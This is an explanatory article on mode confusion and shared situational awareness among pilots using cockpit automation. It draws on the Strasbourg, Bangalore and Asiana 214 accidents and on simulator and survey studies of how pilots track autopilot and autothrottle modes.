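# Mode confusion and shared situational awareness among people who use automated decision tools together

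## What modes, situational awareness and shared awareness are

A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system behaves and what a given input does. For example, pressing a car's accelerator moves the car forward in drive and backward in reverse. A person working alone with such a system has to know which mode is active. When several people run one operation through the same automation, as two pilots do in a cockpit or a shift of operators does in a power-grid control room, each also needs to know what the others have set and what they believe to be true. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, discuss these problems as mode confusion and shared situational awareness.

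### The descent towards Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The approach chart gave a descent slope of 5.5 percent, which the captain correctly converted to 3.3 degrees when briefing his co-pilot. The autopilot let the pilot set the descent either as an angle in degrees (flight path angle mode) or as a rate in hundreds of feet per minute (vertical speed mode). Both modes used the same knob and display window, so a slope of 3.3 degrees appeared as -3.3 and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as -33. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft settled into a descent of 3,300 feet per minute and hit a forested mountain 58 seconds after the descent began, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

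The two settings, an angle of 3.3 degrees and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute, produce very different descents. An aircraft's rate of descent is its speed over the ground multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle, and one knot is about 101 feet per minute. At 137 knots, a normal approach speed, 3.3 degrees gives about 800 feet per minute, the figure the investigators used for comparison. This aircraft was flying at about 170 knots, at which the same angle gives about 990. A descent of 3,300 feet per minute at that speed is a slope of nearly 11 degrees. The aircraft started down from 5,000 feet and struck the mountain at 2,620, a loss of height that would have taken about three minutes at 800 feet per minute.

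The flight recorders did not store the vertical mode and neither pilot mentioned it, so the investigators had to infer it. They ran the last turn and the start of the descent through a numerical model of the aircraft, once in each mode, and compared the results with the recorded data. In angle mode, even the steepest setting the window would accept, 9.9 degrees, produced only about 3,050 feet per minute. The investigators also compared the small jolt that occurs when the autopilot starts to ease the aircraft towards its target rate. In the model, this jolt came at 2,250 feet per minute in vertical speed mode and at about 1,965 in angle mode. In the recording, it came at about 2,250. They concluded that vertical speed mode was "almost certainly" active.

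It is much less certain why the captain dialled 33. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) says that the reason could not be established "with any degree of certainty", and rates two explanations as quite probable. The first is that the captain thought he was in angle mode. The autopilot paired its lateral and vertical modes, heading with vertical speed and track with path angle, and he had been steering by heading because the controller was giving him headings. He may have forgotten to switch pairs before descending, or he may have pressed the wrong button, since an identical one nearby changed the altitude display from feet to metres. The second explanation is that he meant to stay in vertical speed mode and dialled from memory the number he had briefed. The investigators thought a fault in the control panel very improbable. A later summary by the US aviation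 regulator, the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, calls the mode mix-up "highly probable", which is stronger than anything the French investigators wrote. Strasbourg clearly shows how a mode error can kill, although the captain only probably made one.

### Mode error, mode confusion and automation surprise

A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the person believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode. Mode confusion is the underlying false belief about which mode is active or what it will do next. If the captain thought he was in angle mode, he had mode confusion, and dialling 33 was a mode error. If he knew he was in vertical speed mode but dialled a remembered number, he made a slip that had the same result without any mode confusion.

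According to Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, mode errors happen only when the user loses track of the mode and the same action means different things in different modes. Household devices easily meet the second condition. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a remote control that works a television, a stereo, a cable box and a video recorder. Someone watching a tape gets a phone call and presses "mute", but nothing happens, because the remote is still in video-recorder mode and only the television has a mute function. The remote has no display and its buttons look the same in every mode, so the user can identify the mode only by remembering which button they pressed last.

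An automation surprise occurs when a person notices the automation doing something unexpected. Andre and Degani call the phrase ill-defined, with some justification, since it covers both harmless puzzles and sudden emergencies. It is still useful to distinguish it from mode confusion, because a surprise can end the confusion if the person realizes that part of their understanding is wrong. As far as the recordings show, the Strasbourg crew never had such a surprise. The autopilot was still flying the aircraft a second before impact, and neither pilot had tried to break off the descent.

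Modes multiply because designers add functions faster than they add knobs and buttons, so one control ends up doing several jobs. The added functions are useful because customers ask for different things and the most efficient way to climb or descend depends on the circumstances. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways that pilots could have the automation of one airliner change altitude. Each is useful in some situation, but pilots have to know about and keep track of them all. This work tends to increase when the crew is busiest, for instance on final approach.

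Some modes change without anyone touching a control. This happened to Degani in a car. He set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour on a slow, rainy highway, and when the traffic sped up he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control. He lifted his foot and let the car slow down on the ramp, but just below 40 the cruise control took over again and drove the car into the empty intersection at the end. When he and Andre mapped the system's states, they found that this was its only automatic transition. They also found that the switches looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was waiting to resume, so even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told by looking what would happen next.

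Aircraft automation has many more transitions of this kind. The autopilot changes mode when the aircraft reaches an altitude that the crew programmed earlier, and it may also change mode to prevent an unsafe condition. The A320 that crashed at Strasbourg had a protection of the second kind. With the flaps as they were, the autopilot would have left vertical speed mode by itself at 204 knots, but the aircraft hit the mountain at 190 knots. Mode errors on older equipment generally required a person to do something. Sarter and Woods point out that when automation runs alone for long stretches, a person can also err by failing to intervene. They use the term mode awareness for the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Experiments found gaps in this ability even among experienced airline pilots.

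### From one person's awareness to a team's

Mode awareness is a part of situational awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. These three levels come from the engineer Mica Endsley. Each level builds on the one before it, and a person can have the first without the second. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the Strasbourg captain perceived that his airspeed was too high and extended the airbrakes, but he apparently did not ask why the speed was rising. The cause was the steep descent, and without understanding that, he had no reason to project where the descent would end.

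Critics of situational awareness as a concept have a point. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps that found lack of situational awareness was the leading cause, but also acknowledges that the term has no commonly accepted definition. Without one, such a count may partly measure how readily investigators use the term, since nearly any crew that flies into a mountain can be described as unaware of something. The term explains more when investigators can say what the person did not know and where the information was.

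For teams, the literature adds three further terms:

- Team awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness that his or her own job demands.
- Shared situational awareness is narrower, and concerns only the things that several members all need to know: it is the degree to which they have the same awareness of those things.
- A shared mental model is the members' matching understanding of the task, the equipment and one another's roles.

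Mental models last longer than awareness does. Two pilots who both know that one knob serves two modes share part of a mental model. If both also know that the knob is in vertical speed mode right now, they share awareness. Researchers disagree about how much a team has to share. Some hold that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and tools, and that its parts can hold different information as long as it is compatible.

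An invented example shows how a second user can complicate mode confusion. Ana and Ben look after a pump that fills a water tank. The pump's controller has a flow mode, in which the number entered is a rate in litres per minute, and a level mode, in which it is the percentage full at which the pump stops. Ana puts the pump in level mode, enters 60 and walks over to the tank. Ben's screen in the office shows the number but not the mode. He last used the pump in flow mode and wants a gentler flow, so he changes the 60 to 30. The tank is already 45 percent full, so the pump stops, but Ben thinks it is running slowly. Ana hears it stop, concludes that the tank is 60 percent full, and adds the dose of disinfectant for that amount of water, which makes the mixture a third too strong.

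Ben made a mode error. Ana was right about the mode throughout, but she didn't know that Ben had entered a new number. She could hardly have guessed that he would unless she knew that his screen didn't show the mode. Working alone, she only had to track the machine. With Ben there, she also has to track what he has told it to do and what he can see.

Something like this happened on the Air Inter flight, without causing harm. About twenty minutes before the crash, the co-pilot replaced the arrival programmed into the flight computer with one for the opposite runway direction without telling the captain. About four minutes later, the captain put the original runway back and said so. The investigators never established which display format the co-pilot had selected on his own navigation screen.

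Still, a second person may catch the first person's mistake. Suppose two people are each right about the mode 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Then they disagree 9.5 percent of the time, and both are wrong only 0.25 percent of the time. This greatly improves safety, provided that the disagreements are revealed and the mistakes really are independent. People who read the same ambiguous display, or are preoccupied by the same distraction, will tend to be wrong together.

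The Commission of Investigation observed that pilots can check a colleague's work properly only if they stay somewhat apart from it, but that they also need to communicate with the colleague to know what there is to check. It is hard to do both at once. Sarter and Woods considered a stricter remedy, requiring every team member to agree to each input before it took effect. They doubted that this made sense, because it would add to people's work, which automation and teamwork are supposed to reduce.

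### Four questions

Four questions make an accident involving several people and one automated system easier to analyse and to compare with other accidents: what state was the automation in, who could see that state, what did the other people assume, and what could have corrected them?

For Strasbourg, the answer to the question about state is vertical speed mode with a target of 3,300 feet per minute, almost certainly.

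Both pilots could in principle see the mode. The window on the control panel named it in letters, but these were a third the size of the numerals and legible only from directly in front. The main flight display in front of each pilot also named the active mode, and drew a box around it for ten seconds after a change, but a pilot could read this only by looking almost straight at it. That display did not show the target value. The effect of the setting was easier to see, because the vertical speed indicator had reached the end of its scale and turned amber. But both men were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it, and the investigators doubted that either had learned to react to that sign.

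The co-pilot's assumptions can only be inferred. When the captain started the descent, the co-pilot was busy with the flaps, and then with a radio call. The aircraft had turned too tightly and was off the approach track, and from then on the two men talked almost entirely about getting back to it. The investigators concluded that both believed the autopilot was controlling the vertical path safely. About 16 seconds before impact, the captain said quietly that they would have to make sure the aircraft did not descend, while the co-pilot was reporting their position relative to the track.

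Several checks could have corrected them. Air Inter's rules required the pilot who was not flying to call out each change of mode, but the co-pilot missed all six callouts during the final phase. The rules did not require anyone to call out the selected vertical speed or angle, and the main flight display did not show this crucial number either. The procedure also set a minimum height at nine nautical miles from the radio beacon. The aircraft passed that point about 550 feet too low, and neither pilot checked the height.

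The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system to alert the crew to the terrain. In a simulation, such a system gave its first useful warning 18 seconds before impact. The Commission of Investigation estimated that a trained crew would need five or six seconds to react and at most seven more to stop the descent, so in theory there was enough time. But the equipment then available was prone to false alarms on this approach. The investigators thought that a crew that had learned to ignore the alarms would very probably have ignored the real one too, while a crew drilled to pull up at every alarm would very probably have survived.

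In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the Commission of Investigation accepted that the crew had checked each other poorly, but thought that no amount of training could rule out another crew doing the same. It asked for the target value to appear on the main flight display and for the control panel to show it in units that no one could mistake. According to the FAA, the window on later A320s shows a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as -3300.

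## Experiments on whether pilots know what the autopilot is doing

The Strasbourg investigators had to work out from recordings what the crew believed about the mode, but researchers with a simulator can create a similar situation and ask the pilot. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, did this in the early 1990s with pilots of the Boeing 737-300. They studied the aircraft's flight management system, a computer that flies a programmed route, including altitudes and speeds, through the autopilot and the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust.

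### What pilots reported

Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. These pilots had an average of 944 hours on the aircraft. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Of the 19 who had previously flown another aircraft with a "glass cockpit", where computer screens replace most of the dials, 11 percent reported not understanding some modes or features, compared with 54 percent of the rest. Pilots who had been surprised by the automation had more reason to reply, so these percentages may be too high for the airline as a whole.

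The pilots' descriptions are more informative than their ratings. Many of the descriptions concerned vertical navigation, a mode in which the computer calculates a descent and flies it. In 25 reports, pilots could not picture the calculated path, so they could not anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to follow it. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, the autopilot left vertical speed mode because a steep climb or descent had pushed the airspeed out of its target range.

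One crew had planned to cruise at FL310, but a controller told them to level off at FL290. They did so without changing the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the autopilot, autothrottle and vertical navigation were all engaged, yet the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots worked out why, they were past that point and above the calculated path. Once they started the descent, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the path. This set off an alert at air traffic control and brought the aircraft to its maximum speed.

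Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 across fifteen simulator sessions. The crews mastered routine operations within the first few sessions. Later, they struggled with how the modes worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle did during a normal takeoff but be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but does not think of when it matters.

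### The simulator experiment

Sarter and Woods then built a simulated flight around the weak points they had found. Twenty airline pilots each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in airline service and six were finishing their training. An instructor sat in the other seat and played the controller, but left the flight management system to the pilot. The researchers tested the pilots with tasks and failures, and with questions during quiet parts of the flight.

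| Test | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main autothrottle indications during takeoff | 15 missed at least one |
| Give the height at which go-around mode becomes available on landing | 15 could not |
| Describe how to leave approach mode once it is guiding the aircraft to the runway | 7 knew no method that works, and 14 proposed at least one that does not |
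| Explain how the computer holds speed on a calculated descent path | 11 could not |
| Set up an automatic approach | 8 engaged the mode without first selecting a lower altitude, so the descent did not start |

The aborted takeoff shows why the gaps matter. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots described pulling back the levers, reversing the thrust and braking, but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked specifically about the autothrottle, three of them realized their omission. Two others suggested holding the levers back by hand. That would work, but Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who didn't expect the levers to move would be ready to hold them. Four pilots answered correctly at once, though one of them was only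 following what he believed was standard procedure.

Leaving approach mode could be just as urgent, since a controller may order a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. Three methods work, but six pilots wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would also work.

When the aircraft was at about 3,000 feet, the researchers also switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator disappeared from the display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at it. On a normal approach, an aircraft descends from 3,000 feet to the ground in about four minutes.

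The same pilots did well on routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. Fewer than six of the twenty had trouble with any of them. Experience helped with some things. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target and forgot to engage the mode that would use it, but only two of the fourteen experienced pilots did.

Twenty volunteers are a small sample, and several of the tests were closer to an oral exam than to flying. A pilot who can't recite the height at which a mode becomes available may still use the mode correctly. The eight pilots who set up the approach wrongly are better evidence, because they made the error and were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend. Sarter and Woods had also chosen situations they expected to be difficult, so the failure rates show how large the gaps were, but not how often an airline pilot runs into them.

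The experiment casts doubt on surveys, including the researchers' own, because the pilots did worse than the survey answers would suggest. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can avoid a poorly understood mode for years by sticking to the few they know well, and they can't report a gap in their knowledge that no flight has exposed.

### Why pilots lose track

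Previous studies had all dealt with the first generation of glass cockpits. Sarter and Woods then surveyed pilots of the Airbus A320, the type that crashed at Strasbourg, whose automation does more on its own. They also observed pilots in simulations of whole flights. Woods and Sarter (1998) drew this research together in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. They concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, pilots have gaps in their mental models of the automation, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

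These conditions make each other worse. A pilot with a poor mental model doesn't know when to expect a mode change, so doesn't look at the mode display at the right moment. Weak feedback then prevents the pilot from learning from the change and correcting the model. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then, they might have little time to recover.

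Even when feedback is weak, the automation usually does display its mode changes, in small letters on the main flight display. Woods and Sarter distinguish between the availability of data and what they call observability, which depends on how much mental work it takes to understand the data. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes a 1995 experiment that illustrates the difference. Researchers made the autopilot change its vertical mode without a command from the pilot. The display showed every change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended flight path.

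Specialists disagree about the remedy. According to Rosenkrans, the US airlines' trade association advised pilots to scan the mode display deliberately, and a Flight Safety Foundation tool kit recommended calling out every mode change. Woods and Sarter thought that such instructions generally do not redirect attention in a changing situation. They wanted displays that show at a glance what the automation will do next, as the moving map already did for the horizontal route. The Strasbourg crash supports their doubts to some extent, since Air Inter required callouts and the co-pilot missed all six. But callouts are easy to introduce, while a new display takes years to reach an airline's fleet. Boeing researchers proposed reducing the number of modes instead. Their design had seven, compared with about 25 in a typical airliner.

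### Where pilots look

Pilots may miss a mode change because they don't look at the display, or because they look but don't understand what it means. Randall Mumaw of Boeing, Sarter and the psychologist Christopher Wickens tracked pilots' eyes to distinguish between the two. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) reports that ten captains and ten first officers (co-pilots) from two US airlines each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator of the Boeing 747-400, the only type they flew at work. Someone working for the experimenters sat in the second seat. Controllers' instructions repeatedly took the aircraft off its programmed path, so the pilot had to re-engage the navigation modes. Three times, the researchers made the mode display show false information to see whether the pilot noticed. They also removed the glideslope indication, as Sarter and Woods had done.

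The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the indications of how the automation was set. They often did not check that a mode they had selected had engaged, or notice changes that the automation made by itself. In other cases, they looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's path. Both explanations were therefore partly right, but telling pilots to look more often would do less to fix the second problem, because in those cases they had already looked.

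According to a 2004 paper by Mumaw and a Boeing colleague, quoted by Rosenkrans, pilots fail to detect 30 to 40 percent of changes on the mode display, even though a green box briefly surrounds each new mode. Rosenkrans doesn't say which experiment produced this figure, so it may not come from the 747-400 study.

Eye tracking is an imperfect measure of awareness. According to *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, a person can look at an indication without becoming aware of it, or be aware of information without having looked at it. For example, a pilot who feels the nose drop may correctly conclude, without checking the instruments, that the descent has begun. The 747-400 researchers partly allowed for this by recording what the pilots did and testing their mental models after the flight.

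### Whether the findings still hold

All these experiments used aircraft designed in the 1980s and small groups of pilots. Later work has tested larger groups, though mostly with questionnaires. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation did something unexpected, and could use 178 of the replies. In one event, an aircraft is climbing to an assigned altitude and the autopilot has entered altitude capture mode, in which it does not respond to a new altitude setting. The controller then assigns an altitude below the aircraft's present one. The pilot dials it in, but the aircraft continues to climb and does not level off.

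About half the pilots gave only acceptable explanations for this event, and 42 percent gave none. The results for the other events depended on how much of the process the computer handled out of sight. When an autopilot turned too late to line up with the runway, a mistake that a pilot flying by hand can make for the same reason, 83 percent gave only acceptable explanations. Only 21 percent did so when a programmed descent failed to meet its altitude restrictions. That descent used vertical navigation, the mode that had puzzled the 737 pilots a generation earlier. The scoring was fairly lenient, since an answer could count as correct if it named the cause without saying how it produced the behaviour.

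The captains explained the events no better than the first officers did, although they had more flight hours (an average of about 10,900, compared with about 2,400) and rated the flight management system as easier to understand. Only eight pilots said they knew little about automation. This fits the overconfidence that Sarter and Woods suspected, though explaining an event on paper is different from handling one.

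Automation surprises seem to be common and usually harmless. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a survey of 200 airline pilots, mainly in the Netherlands, estimates that each pilot has about three a year. Ninety percent of the surprises did not put the aircraft in an undesired state, and one of the 180 that pilots described led to damage. *Automation Surprise*, a news digest, cites a survey by Joris Field in which 145 pilots reported an average of two mode confusion events a year, with vertical navigation as the greatest source. Both yearly figures are probably too low because they leave out confusion that the pilot never discovered.

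The 2017 survey also addressed a dispute about what causes automation surprises. One theory emphasizes automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. This bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, or to follow automated advice that other evidence contradicts. A rival theory holds that people fit what they see into their current understanding of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. According to *Models of Automation Surprise*, the data favour the rival theory because 59 percent of pilots trusted the system as much after the surprise as before, and only about 21 percent named excessive trust or complacency as a cause.

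That evidence against automation bias is weak, because people are poor judges of their own complacency and continued trust after a surprise could be a symptom of the bias. Pilots most often gave a system malfunction as the cause, in 63 percent of cases. The survey paper interprets this as a lack of understanding, because aviation systems are very reliable. That interpretation may be right for many of the cases, but if the pilots were right, a large share of the surprises were not mode confusion.

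### Whether a second pilot helps

The main experiments tested one pilot at a time, with an instructor or experimenter in the other seat. Airliners have two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. This works best when their mistakes are independent. When most pilots have the same gap in their knowledge, their mistakes are not independent, and one pilot can watch the other closely without noticing anything wrong. If the twenty pilots in the 737 experiment were paired at random, neither pilot would have mentioned disconnecting the autothrottle in the aborted takeoff in 63 percent of the pairs.

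The two pilots' lapses of attention may not be independent either. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (2017), Jarvis writes that very little research has looked at how crews monitor, or at the pilot whose job is to monitor. Jarvis suggests that what accident reports call inadequate monitoring may result from parallel monitoring, in which both pilots watch the instruments in the same way at the same time. When both are looking at the airspeed, for example, neither is watching the mode display.

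In the 2017 survey, 89 percent of pilots had discovered their latest surprise themselves, 7 percent through an alerting system and 5 percent through the other pilot. The last figure is not a fair measure of how much a second pilot helps. The pilots were reporting surprises, and a mistake that a colleague catches early never becomes a surprise. Each pilot also described his or her own experience, and the other pilot may have noticed the same event at the same moment.

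Two pilots can also confuse each other by preferring different modes. Sarter and Woods unexpectedly told their pilots at FL290 to descend because of traffic. Eleven of the fourteen experienced pilots reprogrammed the computer and used vertical navigation, while five of the six trainees chose a simpler mode on the control panel. Both choices were reasonable, but a captain and a new first officer with these habits would expect different settings after the same instruction, and each would have to check a method they seldom used. In the training sessions, pilots new to glass cockpits sometimes held back questions when paired with an experienced colleague because they felt they were slowing the training down, so gaps in knowledge that one pilot could have filled for the other stayed hidden.

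Seniority can also affect how well a crew checks itself. This is one reason airlines train their crews in communication and cross-checking, known as crew resource management (CRM). *Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018) describes an Australian study in which crews appeared to perform worse when the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. The researchers identified workload, relative expertise and differences in status as influences. A mode error can go uncorrected if the first officer notices it but hesitates to correct the captain.

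Rosenkrans recounts reports that pilots filed with a US safety database, including a failure and a success. In December 2007, turbulence from another aircraft struck a Boeing 737-700 during a turn, and the autopilot's guidance switched out of the mode that turns the aircraft to a selected heading. Neither pilot noticed the change or saw that the aircraft was turning too far. It was about 70 degrees off course before a controller corrected them.

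In February 2007, the first officer of a Boeing 757 began a descent in a mode that ignored a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet at a point ahead. The captain was checking the programmed route and the aircraft's position relative to that point. At about 9,400 feet, slightly before they reached it, he told the first officer to pull up. The correction came late, but he was able to make it because of this check of position against route, which could expose the error even if neither pilot had noticed the mode.

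## Two pilots' switches and one autothrottle: Bangalore 1990 and San Francisco 2013

At Strasbourg, one control panel determined how the aircraft descended, and both pilots could in principle read it. On the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 777, the mode that protects airspeed during a hand-flown approach can depend on two switches, one for each pilot. A crew at Bangalore in 1990 and another at San Francisco in 2013 each had one switch off and the other on. Both aircraft kept losing speed and came down short of the runway.

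### Flight directors and autothrottles

A flight director calculates how the aircraft should pitch and bank to follow the selected path, and shows the result as guidance bars in front of each pilot. A pilot flying by hand follows the bars. Each pilot has a switch for their own flight director. Airbus calls the autothrottle autothrust.

A descending aircraft can hold its speed in two ways. In speed mode, the autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold the speed, while the pilot or autopilot uses the nose to control the path. In the other mode, which Airbus calls open descent, the engines stay at idle and the nose controls the speed, so the aircraft must descend steeply enough to maintain it. Open descent suits a long descent from cruising altitude. Close to the ground, it becomes dangerous if the pilot ignores the flight director bars and raises the nose to stay on a shallower path, because the aircraft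 then slows down and the autothrottle leaves the engines at idle.

Airbus had described this danger to A320 operators in a bulletin in April 1989, ten months before the Bangalore accident. For visual approaches, which pilots fly by looking at the runway, Airbus recommended switching off both flight directors, which would put the autothrust in speed mode. Crews that kept them on could control the thrust by hand or descend in vertical speed mode, in which the autothrust also holds the speed.

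### Bangalore, 14 February 1990

Indian Airlines flight 605 approached Bangalore in daylight and clear weather with 146 people on board. Captain Fernandez was flying the first of ten supervised flights he needed to qualify as an A320 captain. Captain Gopujkar, the check pilot, was monitoring him and formally in command. The aircraft hit a golf course about 700 metres short of the runway, bounced and struck an embankment. The accident killed 92 people, including both pilots.

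K. Shivashankar Bhat, a High Court judge, led the inquiry. His *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* (1990) gives two versions of how the cockpit conversation lines up with the flight data, and they differ by a second or two. The times below mostly follow the version by two pilots who assisted him. The target speed was 132 knots.

| Seconds before first impact | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
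|---|---|---|
| 38 | 136 | Fernandez asks for a descent of 700 feet per minute |
| 35 | Just above 132 | The autothrust leaves speed mode, according to the flight recorder |
| 25 | 125 | Gopujkar says they are in idle open descent |
| 21 to 16 | Falling to 119 | The pilots discuss the flight directors |
| 9 | About 110 | Gopujkar asks whether the autopilot is still on |
| 7 | 107 | An automatic protection against very low speed triggers full thrust |

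It is uncertain why the mode changed, because the recorder did not store what the pilots dialled. The aircraft had just begun to level off at an altitude selected earlier, and on the A320s of that time, selecting a new altitude at this stage could change the mode. The *Indian Airlines Accident Report*, by India's Ministry of Civil Aviation, concludes that Gopujkar most probably turned the altitude knob instead of the vertical speed knob beside it. He would then have selected an altitude of 700 feet, far below the airport, instead of a descent of 700 feet per minute. One captain told the inquiry that he had made the same mistake.

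Airbus gives a different explanation in *A320 Accident*. Fernandez had twice asked Gopujkar to set 6,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing. Airbus thinks Gopujkar started to dial in that altitude, saw the automation command a climb, and turned the knob back too far. The two pilots assisting Bhat objected that a climb command would have made the commanded thrust jump, but the recorder showed only a slight rise. Bhat concluded that nobody could identify the cause.

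Whichever explanation is right, the two men were probably thinking about different requests. Fernandez had asked for a new descent rate of 700 feet per minute. Gopujkar answered "Missed approach is", apparently referring to the 6,000 feet, before a radio transmission interrupted him. Nothing on the recording shows that he acknowledged Fernandez's request. Fernandez may well have believed that Gopujkar had set the new rate and that the autothrust was still holding the speed.

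If the recorder was right, this went on for about ten seconds. The two pilots assisting Bhat doubted that part of the data and thought the mode might have changed just before Gopujkar mentioned it. But Gopujkar said the aircraft had been in idle open descent "all this time", which is some evidence against their view.

Gopujkar had correctly named the mode, so ignorance of it was no longer the problem. He also suggested a remedy, asking whether Fernandez wanted the flight directors off. Fernandez agreed, then said he had already put "it" off. Gopujkar replied, "But you did not put off mine." By now each pilot had been told the position of the other's switch. According to Bhat, the crash would not have happened if both switches had been off at any time from about 18 to 13 seconds before impact.

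The pilots seem to have disagreed about whose job it was to switch off the flight directors. An Airbus witness testified that the monitoring pilot should have switched off both at the flying pilot's command. The two pilots advising Bhat agreed that this was normal in manual flight, but thought that whoever switched off one should switch off both. Gopujkar's complaint suggests that he expected Fernandez to switch off both. Airbus observed that the trainee had stopped acting as captain and the check pilot as first officer.

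It is also unclear whether anyone then pressed Gopujkar's switch. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation accepted Bhat's finding that one of the pilots probably tried to turn off Gopujkar's flight director, and that it stayed on and confused him. Another of Bhat's assessors argued that Gopujkar never pressed the switch, since he would have noticed its light and said something. The recorder did not directly store each switch's position, so investigators inferred that the flight director was still on, partly from the fact that the autothrust had not returned to speed mode.

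This may explain why Gopujkar later asked about the autopilot. An engaged autopilot would also have kept the aircraft in idle open descent, so he may have been looking for the reason the mode had not changed. Airbus suggests that he may instead have been prompting his trainee to look at the mode display.

Meanwhile, neither pilot mentioned the speed, which both could see on their displays. The monitoring pilot was supposed to call out any speed more than 5 knots below the target. When Gopujkar named the mode, the speed was already 7 knots below. The aircraft lost 26 knots over 26 seconds. Pushing the thrust levers fully forward at any time up to about nine seconds before impact would have saved it, since the engines took about eight seconds to accelerate from idle. Bhat thought the pilots had spent crucial seconds finding out why they were in the wrong mode when they should have added thrust.

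The pilots had few other cues. An A320's thrust levers do not move when the autothrust changes the thrust, so Fernandez could not feel that the engines were at idle. The two control sticks are not linked, so Gopujkar could not feel Fernandez pulling back on his. The mode display showed idle open descent in the same green as any normal mode.

Airbus later changed the logic so that the automation would leave idle open descent and return to speed mode if the speed fell to the lowest selectable value. It also prevented an idle descent from starting when a pilot changed the selected altitude during levelling-off, and added a spoken warning, "Speed, speed, speed". These changes protect a crew that does not notice the mode. The inquiry also proposed a single master switch for both flight directors, so that pilots would not need to coordinate two. The ministry agreed to refer the proposal to Airbus.

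### San Francisco, 6 July 2013

Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul, hit the seawall in front of the runway in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). As at Bangalore, a captain still training on the aircraft was flying while a more senior pilot supervised him. The runway's glideslope beam was out of service, so they had to judge the descent without it.

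The aircraft approaching San Francisco was too high, so the pilot flying selected flight level change to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel and holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. The crew had already set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was lower than that, so the automation began to add thrust for a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot has put them, so no automation was controlling the speed from then on.

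The instructor could have seen the new mode on his display. He most likely missed it because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow enough to extend the flaps further, according to *Asiana 214* in the trade publication AIN. He told investigators he had assumed the autothrottle was maintaining the speed. The NTSB concluded that the pilot flying also misunderstood how the autothrottle behaved in this situation.

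The pilot flying then asked for the flight director to be turned off. On the 777, the autothrottle returns to speed mode when the autopilot and both flight directors are off. NTSB slides show that the flying pilot's flight director went off while the instructor's was on, and that the two were never off at the same time. Switching both off together, even briefly, would have restored automatic speed control.

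Some Asiana pilots routinely switched off both flight directors and then turned the monitoring pilot's back on. AIN describes this as a company requirement for visual approaches, but the NTSB calls it an informal practice for circling approaches, in which pilots fly around the airport to reach another runway. The NTSB's account is probably more reliable. The NTSB also says that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the practice. A pilot who had learned it only as a habit could easily have thought that only the final arrangement mattered, with one flight director off and the other on, and skipped switching both off first.

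The aircraft passed 500 feet at about its target speed of 137 knots, but it was descending at 1,200 feet per minute with the engines at idle. Nobody made the callouts required at that height. At 90 feet and 110 knots, the instructor said "speed" and pushed the thrust levers forward. By then the aircraft was too low and slow to climb away.

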